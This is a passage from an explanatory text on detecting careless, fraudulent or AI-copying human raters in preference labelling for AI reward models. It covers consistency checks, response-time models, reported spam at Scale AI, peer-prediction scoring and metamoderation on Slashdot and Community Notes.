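This advantage disappears if careful people often change their minds. In their main simulations of pay, Liu and colleagues set δ at 0.02, which means that a fully attentive rater contradicts only 1% of earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of AI answers to questions they had asked in the past. Ten of them returned three days later to judge 75 of the same pairs, and they preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. The sample is small, and some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other answer. But if fully attentive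 raters repeated only 68% of their choices, the same test would take about 1,900 repeats, twice the number of expert labels in the example.

Repeated items are more practical for catching the worst raters. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, with at least 20 other items before each one so that raters don't remember their earlier answer. A rater who flipped a coin would match 15 or more of 20 earlier choices only about 2% of the time. In their example, a project that pays for 10,000 labels at 50 cents each would need 500 more, adding $250 to a budget of $5,000.

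### Low effort or a hard question?

A rater who contradicts earlier choices may be careless or may have faced a question with no clear answer. The formula doesn't separate these cases because it contains only the product η(1 − δ). A rater who makes the same choice on 75% of repeats might be fully attentive to difficult pairs (η = 1, δ = 0.5) or half-attentive to easy ones (η = 0.5, δ = 0).

One check is whether raters contradict themselves more on hard pairs than on easy ones. Someone who clicks at random will be equally inconsistent on both, while a careful rater will mostly waver on close calls. The results of *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* fit the pattern of careful raters. People kept 73.9% of the choices they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% of those they had marked "slightly better". With only 75 comparisons, however, a gap this large could easily be due to chance.

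Ghafouri and colleagues investigated the question in two larger datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale, and some of them scored exactly the same answer to the same prompt more than once. The researchers found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points, and sorted them into four types:

| Type of response | Share of cases | Example | Scores from one rater |
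|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no real opinion | 57% | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference: formed on the spot | 32% | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact: the task failed to capture a judgment | 9% | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47, 1 |
| Genuine preference, not yet settled | 2% | A reply agreeing with a political statement | 63, 85 |

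The researchers sorted the cases mainly by content. If they couldn't imagine a reason to prefer one greeting to another, they classed the inconsistency as a non-attitude. But a rater who wasn't reading could also have scored the greeting 10, 50 and 100. The researchers blame inattention only for some of the measurement artifacts, and they acknowledge that they can't observe what raters were thinking. The percentages describe only inconsistent responses, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are overall.

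The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains people's ratings of how harmful it would be for an AI to answer various requests. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent except for wording. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's two scores were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The researchers see such gaps as a sign that raters constructed their preferences from surface details. However, the average scores for the two reactor requests were 79.6 and 64.7, a difference that random clicking wouldn't explain. Many raters apparently found the first version more alarming, and some may have had a reason to.

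PluriHarms is also the source of the earlier result that filtering changed 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm. For that result, it measured each rater's consistency without using repeated items, by comparing how widely the rater's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, with the variation in random selections of the same rater's scores. It then simulated majority votes by groups of five. Compared with votes drawn from all raters, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. The more consistent half also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average.

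This shows that the verdicts depend on who votes, but not that the consistent raters were more careful. Someone who gives 90 to anything involving weapons will look very consistent. A rater who reads each request and distinguishes a history question from a bomb recipe will have widely spread scores within the same theme, so the filter may remove them. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this filtering would improve a reward model.

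The study offers some evidence that inconsistency depends more on the questions than on the raters. In its statistical model, differences between themes account for about half of the variation in inconsistency, and differences between raters for only about 11%. The study also reports that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks, but gives no figures for this. The differences between themes might not reflect rater error, because a theme that mixes mild and severe requests should produce more varied scores even from perfect raters. On balance, the evidence suggests that hard or ambiguous questions cause much of the inconsistency, but it doesn't establish how much. Developers could learn more by repeating easy pairs as well as difficult ones.

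### Why speed is ambiguous

Survey researchers often treat very fast answers as careless. *The Relationship of Insufficient Effort Responding and Response Styles* (Alarcon and Lee, 2022) describes a common rule that flags people who average less than two seconds per item. In the experiment by Goldammer and colleagues, a randomly chosen person who was careless throughout had an 87% chance of being faster than a randomly chosen careful one. For people who were careless only in the last third, the figure was 68%, because their average time included 40 honest answers.

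Any time cutoff will also flag some quick but careful people. Ulitzsch and colleagues instead use a mixture model, which treats the recorded times as a mix of attentive and careless responses and estimates the probability that each response is careless. They adapted it from a model of guessing on school tests, in which an attentive person's time depends on their usual speed and on how long the item normally takes. Guesses are faster, and their timing depends on neither. Suppose one label in ten is careless, and a five-second response to a particular pair is ten times as likely from a careless rater as from an attentive one. A five-second label then has about a 53% chance of being careless, which is too uncertain to justify accusing the rater.

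Because the model evaluates individual responses, a developer can keep a rater's good labels from the start of a session and discount the later ones. Ulitzsch and colleagues also warn that removing careless people altogether can bias the results, because carelessness is related to characteristics such as education and personality.

Researchers in preference learning interpret speed in almost the opposite way. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) draws on psychological findings that people choose faster when their preference is stronger. The standard explanation is the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up unevenly in favor of one option or the other as a person compares them, and the person chooses when it reaches a set level. The evidence reaches that level sooner when the difference between the options is large.

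If the times are ignored, this model gives the same choice probabilities as the Bradley-Terry formula, a connection that *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) also describes. In the version used by *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), the choices and average decision times are:

| Score difference between answers | Chance of choosing the higher-scoring answer | Average decision time, compared with a tie |
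|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 73% | 92% |
| 3 | 95% | 60% |
| 5 | 99% | 39% |

In the last two rows, the choice rates are nearly the same, 95% and 99%, but the decision times are clearly different, so the times give more information about how strong the preference is.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses response times to train a reward model. It ranks a rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the model to give larger score differences to the faster ones. It compares times only within one rater or a similar group, because some people are faster than others and some tasks take longer. In simulations, the method matched standard training with 61% to 83% of the data. However, the response times in those tests were also simulated, and the experiment with language models used agreement between raters instead of time.

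Careless labels could cause serious trouble for a method that treats faster choices as stronger preferences. If a rater judges carefully for an hour and then clicks through the last 50 pairs in two seconds each, a survey researcher would suspect those 50 labels, but the method would treat them as the rater's strongest preferences. Comparing each rater only with themselves doesn't help, because this rater's speed changed during the session. Grouping labels by session, as Kaufmann and colleagues suggest, wouldn't help either unless the developer split the session where the rushing began.

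Answer length can settle some cases, because a rater has to read before deciding and the drift-diffusion model describes only the time spent deciding. Two 300-word answers take more than two minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so a four-second choice between them is suspicious however strong the preference. But one answer may be a refusal or obvious nonsense that a careful rater can reject at a glance. A slow response doesn't prove care, since the rater may have left the room.

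### Runs and other habits

The simplest test for a fixed rule counts the longest run of identical answers. In the experiment by Goldammer and colleagues, it did no better than chance at detecting people who were careless in the last third, and it was among the weakest measures even for those who were careless throughout. Ulitzsch and colleagues explain that run lengths miss people who answer at random, while tests of internal consistency miss people who give the same answer every time. Using both helps, but each additional test can also flag more people who answered carefully.

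Some of those people have what survey researchers call a response style, such as a tendency to choose the ends of a scale. Alarcon and Lee note that this can look like carelessness when all the statements point in the same direction. Surveys therefore often include reversed statements, so that a person who always agrees will contradict themselves. Swapping the sides of the two answers serves the same purpose in a preference task. If the preferred answer appears on a random side, a careful rater will choose the same side ten or more times in a row about once in 1,000 comparisons, but 20 or more times in a row only about once in a million comparisons.

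Neither swapping sides nor counting runs will catch a rater who always chooses the longer answer. The developer can check how often each rater chooses the longer answer, but a careful rater who values detail may also choose it often. Pairs in which the longer answer is plainly worse are a better test, because a careful rater will choose the shorter one.

When careless raters share a habit, their errors don't cancel out. Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan (2026), in *More than just noise*, studied 1,112 Turkish university students who filled in a paper survey about sustainable development. One item told them to choose "Neutral", and 126 students (11.3%) chose something else. The researchers had expected careless answers to be mostly random or in the middle of the scale, but 96.8% of those 126 students had chosen "Agree" or "Strongly agree". Random answers would have split about evenly between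 agreement and disagreement, so these students were apparently agreeing without reading.

When Ertuna and colleagues removed the 126 students, reliability improved in the two parts of the survey that contained reversed statements and hardly changed in the third. If the careless answers had been random, reliability should have improved in all three parts. But the 96.8% applies only to students who failed the item. Anyone who chose "Neutral" throughout would have passed, so we can't tell from the survey how many careless students did that.

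### Written reasons

Asking raters to explain a choice can reveal reasons that their labels alone don't show. If the rater in the election example writes "B is right that there are 270 electors", the developer knows theError was honest and can correct it. "B explains the process better" suggests a difference in priorities. Written reasons are therefore one of the few direct checks for legitimate disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters for a similar purpose, because a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency test while measuring something the developer didn't intend.

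The evidence that written reasons can identify careless raters is weaker. As described earlier, required free-text answers exposed spammers in the Mechanical Turk survey, but participants in Wu's experiment fluently justified choices they hadn't made. An irrelevant reason therefore suggests carelessness more strongly than a sensible reason suggests care. Raters can also now have a chatbot write the reason, which weakens the check further. Careful raters may look careless if they write little or are working in a second language.

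### Paying for consistency

Checks can influence how raters work as well as identify which ones to drop. Liu and colleagues model a company that can't observe how attentive a rater is and pays according to the results of n checks, such as repeated pairs. The rater chooses how attentive to be, and more attention takes more effort. The researchers compare the company's result with an ideal case in which it can observe attentiveness.

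The analysis covers two kinds of contract. Under a linear contract, pay rises steadily with the share of checks passed. A two-level contract pays a base salary plus a fixed bonus for reaching a target. As the number of checks, n, grows, the shortfall from the ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/n under linear contracts and more slowly, in proportion to 1/√(n log n), under two-level contracts. Raising n from 100 to 400 would therefore cut the shortfall to a quarter of its size under a linear contract, but only to about 44% under a two-level contract.

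The difference comes from luck. Suppose the company offers a bonus for matching 92 of 100 earlier choices. A fully attentive rater who matches 95% on average will still miss the bonus about 6% of the time. People generally dislike such risks, so the company has to offer more to make the job worthwhile. Under linear pay, one unlucky mismatch costs only a hundredth of the variable pay. Liu and colleagues prove that no other kind of contract can make the shortfall shrink faster than 1/n. If raters didn't mind risk, a linear contract could reach the ideal with any number of checks. These results describe how quickly the shortfall shrinks, though, and don't guarantee that linear pay is better with only a few checks.

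The model's larger weakness is that it assumes careless raters choose at random. Real raters can also follow a rule, and paying for consistency gives them a reason to. Someone who always picks the longer answer will match 100 out of 100 earlier choices without reading the answers, and will earn more than a careful rater who matches 95. To remove that advantage, the company would also have to base pay on known-answer items that raters can't recognize, including some where the longer, more confident answer is wrong.

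## Fabricated answers and scoring raters against each other

A rater who always picks the longer answer may only be saving effort. Other raters submit gibberish, pass off a chatbot's verdict as their own, or choose the worse answer on purpose. Many of the checks described so far work poorly against these raters, because people who intend to deceive can adapt. Chatbot use is especially hard to detect, because a chatbot will get easy known-answer items right and will usually make the same choice if the rater pastes in the same pair a week later.

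### Spam at Scale AI

Scale AI hires contractors through platforms such as Remotasks and Outlier to produce training data for AI developers. In June 2025, just after Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of the company, Inc. magazine published an investigation of Scale AI's earlier work for Google. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarizes what Inc. found in internal documents about Bulba Experts, a program meant to employ specialists in relevant fields. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the program with spam, which the documents describe as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes".

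A former manager who reviewed the contributors' work told Inc. that nobody verified the degrees clients had asked for. The manager also said another team at Scale AI once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's group. Former contractors said that many spammers still got paid and that some the company caught came back using a VPN, which hides a user's location.

A Scale AI spokesperson said the story contained many inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before customers received anything. Both accounts could be largely true. The documents are good evidence that spam entered the program, but Landymore gives no figure for how much of it reached Google.

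The documents' description of spam also covers several kinds of failure. Gibberish is hard to produce in good faith, but someone without a physics degree who is assigned to a physics project will write incorrect information even when doing their best, and the fault lies mainly with whoever assigned the work. Scale AI's countermeasures didn't separate these cases either. Memos called for rejecting or removing contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela, which would remove honest workers along with spammers. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that other company files labeled some workers as "cheating" and listed others as "mistakenly banned".

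Sometimes the deception is about who did the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in rater accounts. The owner of a US or European account hires someone in another country to do the tasks, and the two split the wage. The hired worker may judge every answer carefully, but the developer will credit the labels to the wrong person. If several people share the account, any record of the supposed rater's skill or consistency will also be wrong.

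Deliberate sabotage also happens. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes a contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, who was careless on some items, choosing at random without paying attention, and acted in bad faith on others, choosing the worst output on purpose. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too.

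### Low effort without ill intent

Working conditions can lead people to label carelessly even when they don't intend to deceive anyone. The Guardian's *How thousands of ‘overworked, underpaid’ humans train Google’s AI to seem smart* reports that contractors who rate answers from Google's models face grueling deadlines and earn $16 to $21 an hour. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers, has sections on time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on interviews with more than 50 contractors for Outlier and its competitors, and reports that Outlier mostly didn't pay for time spent in training and meetings.

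Suppose a company allows five minutes per comparison. Reading two 300-word answers takes more than two minutes, which leaves less than three to check the facts in both, choose, and perhaps write a reason. A rater who tries to verify the number of presidential electors may exceed the limit, but can stay within it by trusting the more confident answer. A label chosen that way is careless by the task's standard, but replacing the rater won't help if the new one has the same time limit.

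These reports rely heavily on workers' own accounts and don't measure how much label quality suffers, but they give a developer reason to check the time limit before concluding that a fast rater is dishonest. Developers could also monitor workers more closely, but this can cause resentment. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (2026) covers accusations that Scale AI spied on its AI trainers.

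### Raters who secretly use AI

Cox found that companies had dismissed several contractors on OpenAI projects for using AI in their work. One contractor said "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said its contracts prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done it.

How it confirms this is less clear. According to an internal document, contractors who review others' work should not use AI detectors, because "they are not reliable". They are supposed to judge the overall pattern and not tell the person they suspect why, since that could help the person hide it better. The signs they look for include repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, any of which a careful rater could also show.

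One contractor who admitted using AI told Cox, "I'm not a bad person or worker. I just needed a little boost." Submitting a chatbot's judgment as one's own is still bad faith, but the motive may be closer to fatigue than sabotage, and the chatbot's label may be right.

The best-known estimate of how often crowd workers submit AI-generated text comes from Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk $1 to summarize the abstract of a medical paper, and collected 46 summaries from 44 people. They then trained a detector on summaries people had written before ChatGPT and on ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts. The detector classified 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as AI-generated at the ordinary cutoff and 15 (33%) at a stricter one.

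The researchers also recorded keystrokes. Five workers typed everything, and the detector classified all five as human. Of the 13 pasted summaries that shared almost no wording with the original abstract, it classified 10 as AI-generated, as one would expect if the workers had pasted them from a chatbot. These results make the classifications fairly believable, but the sample is tiny, so the statistical uncertainty runs from 20% to 45% for the lower estimate and from 31% to 61% for the higher one.

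The figure is now mostly of historical interest. It describes one tedious writing task in June 2023, and the marketplace closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*. The method also can't be applied to preference labels, because a detector needs text to examine and a click on answer A looks the same whether or not a chatbot suggested it.

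Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from online workers, 44 had seen AI-generated responses. That share doesn't show how many workers use AI, because it includes only researchers who noticed the problem. Researchers with more than five years' experience reported AI-generated responses more often (60%), which suggests that some of the others had missed them.

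Among the 44 researchers who found AI-generated answers, the most common signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion, each of which 28 researchers mentioned. Nine had workers who volunteered that they had used AI. Almost all of the 44 had expected the problem, and about three quarters of those had taken precautions, most often a warning or an attention check. Of the 44, 25 excluded the AI-generated answers, while six kept them without special treatment. Nine of the 155 survey respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

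### When the AI's help is open

A developer could remove the secrecy by giving every rater an AI suggestion to review, which would be enough if secrecy were the main problem. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this approach in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* with 410 annotators, who read quotes from community discussions, such as conversations in New York about COVID-19 vaccines, and marked the themes in each. Five people labeled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some annotators worked alone, and others saw labels suggested by an AI model.

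Without help, the majority chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had suggested. When annotators could see the suggestions, the majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the interface presented them. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI didn't restore their independence.

These annotators don't appear to have been careless. They spent at least as long on each quote as those who worked alone, although they had to answer an extra question about the suggestions. They failed simple comprehension checks no more often, and they mostly reported understanding the task better. A developer who looked at time spent and known-answer items would have found nothing wrong.

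Agreement between annotators would have looked better as well. When the suggestions were already highlighted on the screen, 38% of them were accepted by all five annotators, compared with 8% when the annotators couldn't see them. Seeing suggestions as text also raised the number of quotes under the theme "basing decisions on data" from 4 to 19. Schroeder and colleagues point out that such labels will make the AI look better in an evaluation. GPT-4's average accuracy score (F1, where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.47 against the unassisted labels to 0.79 against the assisted ones.

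Letting raters use AI openly removes the deception but leaves much of the AI's influence on their labels. The developer knows which labels the AI could have affected and what it suggested, so they can compare those labels with a sample of unassisted ones. When raters use AI secretly, the developer has neither piece of information. The experiment used a subjective task and non-specialist workers, and experts might resist the suggestions more.

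### Apathetic, adversarial and arbitrary votes

Volunteers have no wage to protect, so their motives differ from those of paid raters. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. The site uses the Bradley-Terry formula to rank the chatbots from these votes. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) divides the site's bad votes into three kinds. Apathetic voters don't care and click more or less at random. Adversarial voters want to push a particular model up the ranking. Arbitrary votes come from people who try to judge well, but on questions where the choice depends on taste or the answers are hard to tell apart.

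To see how much apathy matters, the researchers took 55,000 real votes on 64 models and treated them as correct. They replaced a percentage of them with random votes, recalculated the ranking and followed three models:

| Model | Original rank | 1% random votes | 5% random votes | 10% random votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
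| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

With 10% random votes, two of the three models moved five places, one up and one down. The three models together appear in fewer than 10% of the comparisons, so each model's rank depends on relatively few votes, and where models are closely matched, a five-place change may reflect only a small change in score. Zhao and colleagues also could not estimate how many real voters are apathetic. In a similar test, deliberately casting 10% of the votes for one of the three models raised it by at least four places, whichever model was chosen.

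To study arbitrary votes, the researchers then recruited four computer science students who were committed to the task, had unlimited time and could ask questions. The students rated answers to open-ended questions such as "How can the education system be improved?" on five qualities, including reasoning and writing style. Their agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

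This is why apathetic and arbitrary votes look alike. If careful people agree on such questions barely more often than chance, disagreeing with the other raters isn't evidence of carelessness. The two kinds of vote still deserve different treatment. Zhao and colleagues argue that arbitrary votes carry information, because an even split among careful voters shows that two models are about equally good on that kind of question. We can't learn anything about the models from an even split if the voters didn't read the answers.

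They suggest looking for apathetic users instead of apathetic votes. People who disagree about individual answers tend to agree more about which models are better overall, so a user whose votes imply a very strange ranking is suspicious. This method is close to Cai and Li's attentiveness estimate and has the same weaknesses.

### Peer prediction

When several raters judge the same comparisons, as in many paid projects, a developer can use their agreement in a more discriminating way. Peer prediction scores raters on how well their answers predict one another's, without any known answers. The idea dates from a 2005 paper by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, describe a later version called correlated agreement. For a choice between two options, the score is

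score = (how often two raters agree on the same question) − (how often their answers match on different questions)

Subtracting the second term removes agreement that has nothing to do with the question. Suppose that 5% of messages in a moderation task are toxic and careful raters classify 90% of messages correctly, making their mistakes independently. Two careful raters will agree on 82% of messages. Someone who labels everything "not toxic" will agree with a careful rater on 86%, and will look better than a careful rater if the company only counts agreement. But this person's answer also matches the careful rater's answer to a different message 86% of the time, so their score is zero. For two careful raters, the second term is about 76%, which leaves a score of 0.06.

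In a preference task, the two options are usually closer to evenly balanced. Suppose that answer A is better in half of the comparisons, that careful raters again choose correctly 90% of the time, and that some raters copy the verdicts of an AI that also picks A half the time:

| Pair of raters | Agree on the same question | Match on different questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two careful raters | 82% | 50% | 0.32 |
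| Two who always answer "A" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Two who copy the same AI | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The careful pair scores well because the same facts about the answers guide both raters. The pair who always answer "A" agree perfectly but score zero, because they would agree just as perfectly on unrelated questions. The rule fails to catch the copiers because their answers vary together from question to question, as careful answers do, and match even more closely. They would score 0.50 even if the AI's verdicts were no better than coin flips.

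A rater can score higher by copying an AI than by rating carefully if enough other raters copy the same AI. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the raters. A copier paired with a careful rater then scores 0.16, half of what two careful raters score, but the careful rater in that pair also scores only 0.16. In this example, copying scores higher than careful rating once about a third of the raters copy the same AI.

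The score also can't always separate honest error from careless judgment. Independent mistakes lower it, as they should, but a shared misconception can raise it, just as it causes errors in Dawid and Skene's method. A careful rater whose tastes are the opposite of everyone else's could score below zero.

### Subtracting what an AI would have answered

To correct for copying, Zhang and colleagues have the company label the questions itself, using an AI. The score is then the raters' agreement on the same question minus their agreement on different questions that the AI labeled the same way.

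If the example is limited to comparisons where the company's AI chose A, two copiers using that AI always answer "A", and nothing distinguishes them from people who give that answer to everything. They match 100% of the time on both the same question and different ones, so their score falls from 0.50 to zero. The careful raters still disagree with the AI when they think it is wrong, and they tend to do so on the same questions. They agree 82% of the time on the same question and about 55% on different ones, so their score falls only from 0.32 to 0.27.

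Real chatbots don't give identical answers every time. If every run, including the company's own, departs from the AI's usual verdict on a random 10% of questions, the copiers keep a corrected score of about 0.12. In real data, Zhang and colleagues also found that asking the same model again for labels reduced the leftover agreement between AI and human labels but didn't eliminate it. As long as the company used the same model as the cheater, two people's labels consistently had more in common than a person's and the AI's. With a different model, the correction was often weaker.

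To test the method, the researchers used three sets of judgments about social media comments and one set of 10,461 preference comparisons between AI answers, each with labels from two ordinary labelers and two experts. They replaced some labelers with simulated cheaters: up to 20% who copied GPT-4, up to 20% who answered at random, and up to 20% who nearly always gave the most common answer. The table shows the probability that a genuine labeler scores higher than a cheater, where 0.5 is chance:

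| Judgment | Simple agreement | Dawid and Skene's method | Peer prediction | Peer prediction corrected for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferences between AI answers | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The correction adds only one or two points for the comments but 15 for the preference data. It also makes bad outcomes less likely. In the worst tenth of the simulated mixtures, ordinary peer prediction scored 0.43 or less on preferences, so it ranked cheaters above genuine labelers more often than not. The corrected version scored 0.77 or less in its worst tenth.

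Even 0.85 is too low to justify dismissing anyone on the score alone, since a cheater would outrank a genuine labeler about 15% of the time. Some genuine labelers scored below the average cheater. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these labelers may have had harder questions, or may have cheated in the original dataset, whose answers the test treats as honest. The correction also isn't always the best choice, because the older methods can work well when there are few copiers or when each uses a different AI, which makes them stand out.

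The company can run the AI on only some of the questions. Labeling half of them was enough to beat ordinary peer prediction in nearly all the tests, and 20% was sometimes enough. If the company doesn't know which AI the raters might be using, it can calculate the score with several AIs and keep the lowest.

A more basic problem is that the method rewards people only for what they know beyond the AI. If the AI in the example were right 95% of the time instead of 70%, the careful raters' corrected score would drop from 0.27 to 0.06, because there would be few questions on which they could agree with each other and not with the AI. Distinguishing them from copiers would then take many more labels. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and three small open models, all far behind current ones. They acknowledge that if AI greatly outperforms people at a task, the score may reward the wrong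 kind of agreement. The approach should stay useful for longer on matters of taste, where raters are the authority on their own preferences.

### Cheap signals and spot checks

An AI's verdict and an answer's length are both examples of what Zhang and colleagues call a "cheap signal", something raters can report with little effort and that other raters will report too. Two raters who always choose the longer answer will match on every shared question and about half the time across different questions, so they get the same score of 0.50 as the copiers. Neither needs to know the other exists. Confident tone could work the same way, in which case the scoring system would reward raters for favoring careless assertion.

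The company can correct for length as it does for AI labels, by comparing questions in which the longer answer is on the same side. But it can only correct for signals it has thought of. More sophisticated cheating is harder to remove. For example, a rater might form a real opinion, look at the AI's verdict, and combine the two in whatever way best predicts other raters' labels. Zhang and colleagues prove that such mixtures can sometimes score higher than honesty if the company's AI labels don't capture everything the cheaters' labels have in common. They conclude that catching this kind of cheating may require substantial checking against known answers.

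The usual response is to add occasional spot checks, in which an expert inspects a random sample of labels and the results set part of the raters' pay. Coordinating on a shortcut then no longer guarantees a reward, because the expert hasn't adopted it, and raters don't know which labels the company will check.

Suppose careful raters match the expert 90% of the time and copiers 70%, and that the extra effort of judging a pair carefully costs a rater the equivalent of 20 cents. If the expert checks 5% of the labels, care reduces the chance of a detected mismatch by only one percentage point per label. To make care worthwhile, the company would have to charge raters $20 for each detected mismatch, while the job might pay only 50 cents a label. A careful rater would lose an average of 10 cents per label to honest errors and differences of taste.

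The company could use a smaller charge if it concentrated the checks on raters with low corrected peer-prediction scores. If the expert checked a quarter of those raters' labels, a charge of $4 would be enough. The careful rater would still lose 10 cents on average, because the smaller charge would apply five times as often. The company would therefore have to raise the base pay to avoid punishing honest mistakes.

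## Metamoderation on Slashdot and Community Notes

Expert checks are too expensive to cover more than a small share of labels, so some websites have their users check one another. On Slashdot, a technology news site, some users moderated comments and others judged whether the moderators had been fair, which the site called metamoderation. Community Notes, the fact-checking program on X (formerly Twitter), uses a formula to compare each contributor's past ratings with the final results and drop the ratings of people who disagree with those results too often. Both systems measure whether other people would have decided the same way, but neither records how much effort anyone made.

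### How Slashdot judged its moderators

In 2003, the median Slashdot story drew 257 comments. Each comment had a score from −1 to 5, and readers could hide the low-scoring ones. Lampe and Resnick (2004), in *Slash(dot) and Burn*, describe how the process worked:

1. The site chose moderators from among users with high "karma", a reputation score that people earned partly by writing comments that others rated well.
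2. Each moderator received five points to use within three days.
3. Each point raised or lowered a comment's score by 1. The moderator had to pick a reason from a list, such as "Insightful" or "Funny" for a higher score and "Offtopic" or "Troll" for a lower one.
4. Other users, the metamoderators, saw the comment and the moderator's reason. They could also open the surrounding discussion before marking the decision "fair" or "unfair".

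According to Chen, Xu and Whinston (2009), in *Moderated Online Communities and User-Generated Content*, these verdicts could change the moderator's karma and therefore the chance of being chosen again. The verdicts didn't correct the comment's score, so a good comment that someone had unfairly marked down recovered only if another moderator found it and spent a point on it.

Slashdot's metamoderators judged whether a moderator's decision was "fair", which was a looser test than whether it was "correct". In its help page, *Moderation and Metamoderation*, Slashdot gives the example of a comment that the moderator called "Insightful" and the metamoderator would have called "Informative". Both labels raise the score by 1, so Slashdot advises marking the decision fair. It also tells moderators that disagreeing with a comment is not a valid reason to mark it down. Metamoderators could therefore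 accept a decision they wouldn't have made themselves, which left some room for honest differences. But "unfair" was a single category, so a moderator who misread a joke got the same verdict as one who acted on a grudge.

### What two months of logs showed

Lampe and Resnick analyzed Slashdot's logs from May 31 to July 30, 2003. The logs contained 293,608 moderations by about 24,000 people and 1,576,937 metamoderations by about 19,000, or roughly five verdicts for each decision. Metamoderators agreed with 92% of the decisions they reviewed, including 94% of those to raise a score but only 77% of those to lower one. For 453 moderators, about 2% of the total, more than half of the verdicts were unfavorable.

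The 92% agreement rate may be inflated, because nobody reviewed the metamoderators and some may have clicked "fair" every time without reading. If a quarter of all verdicts were automatic, the rest would have agreed with about 89% of decisions. Still, the verdicts clearly carried some information, because later moderators were more likely to reverse the decisions that metamoderators considered unfair.

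When at least two thirds of metamoderators disagreed with a decision, another moderator reversed it only 34% of the time if it had raised the comment's score and 40% of the time if it had lowered it. Moderators were much less likely to correct mistakes on comments that fewer of them were reading. They corrected 25% of unfair negative decisions on comments with a score of −1, but 57% on comments with a score of 4. They also corrected fewer unfair negative decisions late in a discussion (12%) than early on (33%).

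A developer who copies this system should expect the same problem, because barring a bad rater from future work leaves that rater's old labels in the dataset unless someone corrects or deletes them.

As of June 2026, Slashdot's help page still describes metamoderation as a way for users to "rate the rating", open to anyone whose account is among the oldest 92.5% on the site. The page doesn't give participation figures or explain how a verdict now affects a moderator's standing. The detailed evidence on how well the system works is still from 2003.

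### Separating helpfulness from viewpoint

Slashdot's metamoderators mostly shared a community and its norms. Community Notes, which began in 2021 as Birdwatch, faced a harder problem because its contributors disagree about politics. They write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate the notes "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". An early version selected notes that at least 84% of raters found helpful, so one large political camp could get a note selected on its own.

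Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the formula that replaced this rule. It counts a "helpful" rating as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0, and predicts each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average tendency to rate notes helpful, and i_u is how generous the rater is. The last term is large when the rater's viewpoint, f_u, matches the note's slant, f_n. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's general helpfulness after accounting for the others. The program infers viewpoints from which raters tend to agree with each other, without being given labels for who is on the left or the right.

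Suppose μ is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and the two camps have viewpoints of +1 and −1. A hundred people rate each of two notes, 90 from the first camp and 10 from the second:

| | First camp: "helpful" | Second camp: "helpful" | Overall | General helpfulness (i_n) | Slant (f_n) |
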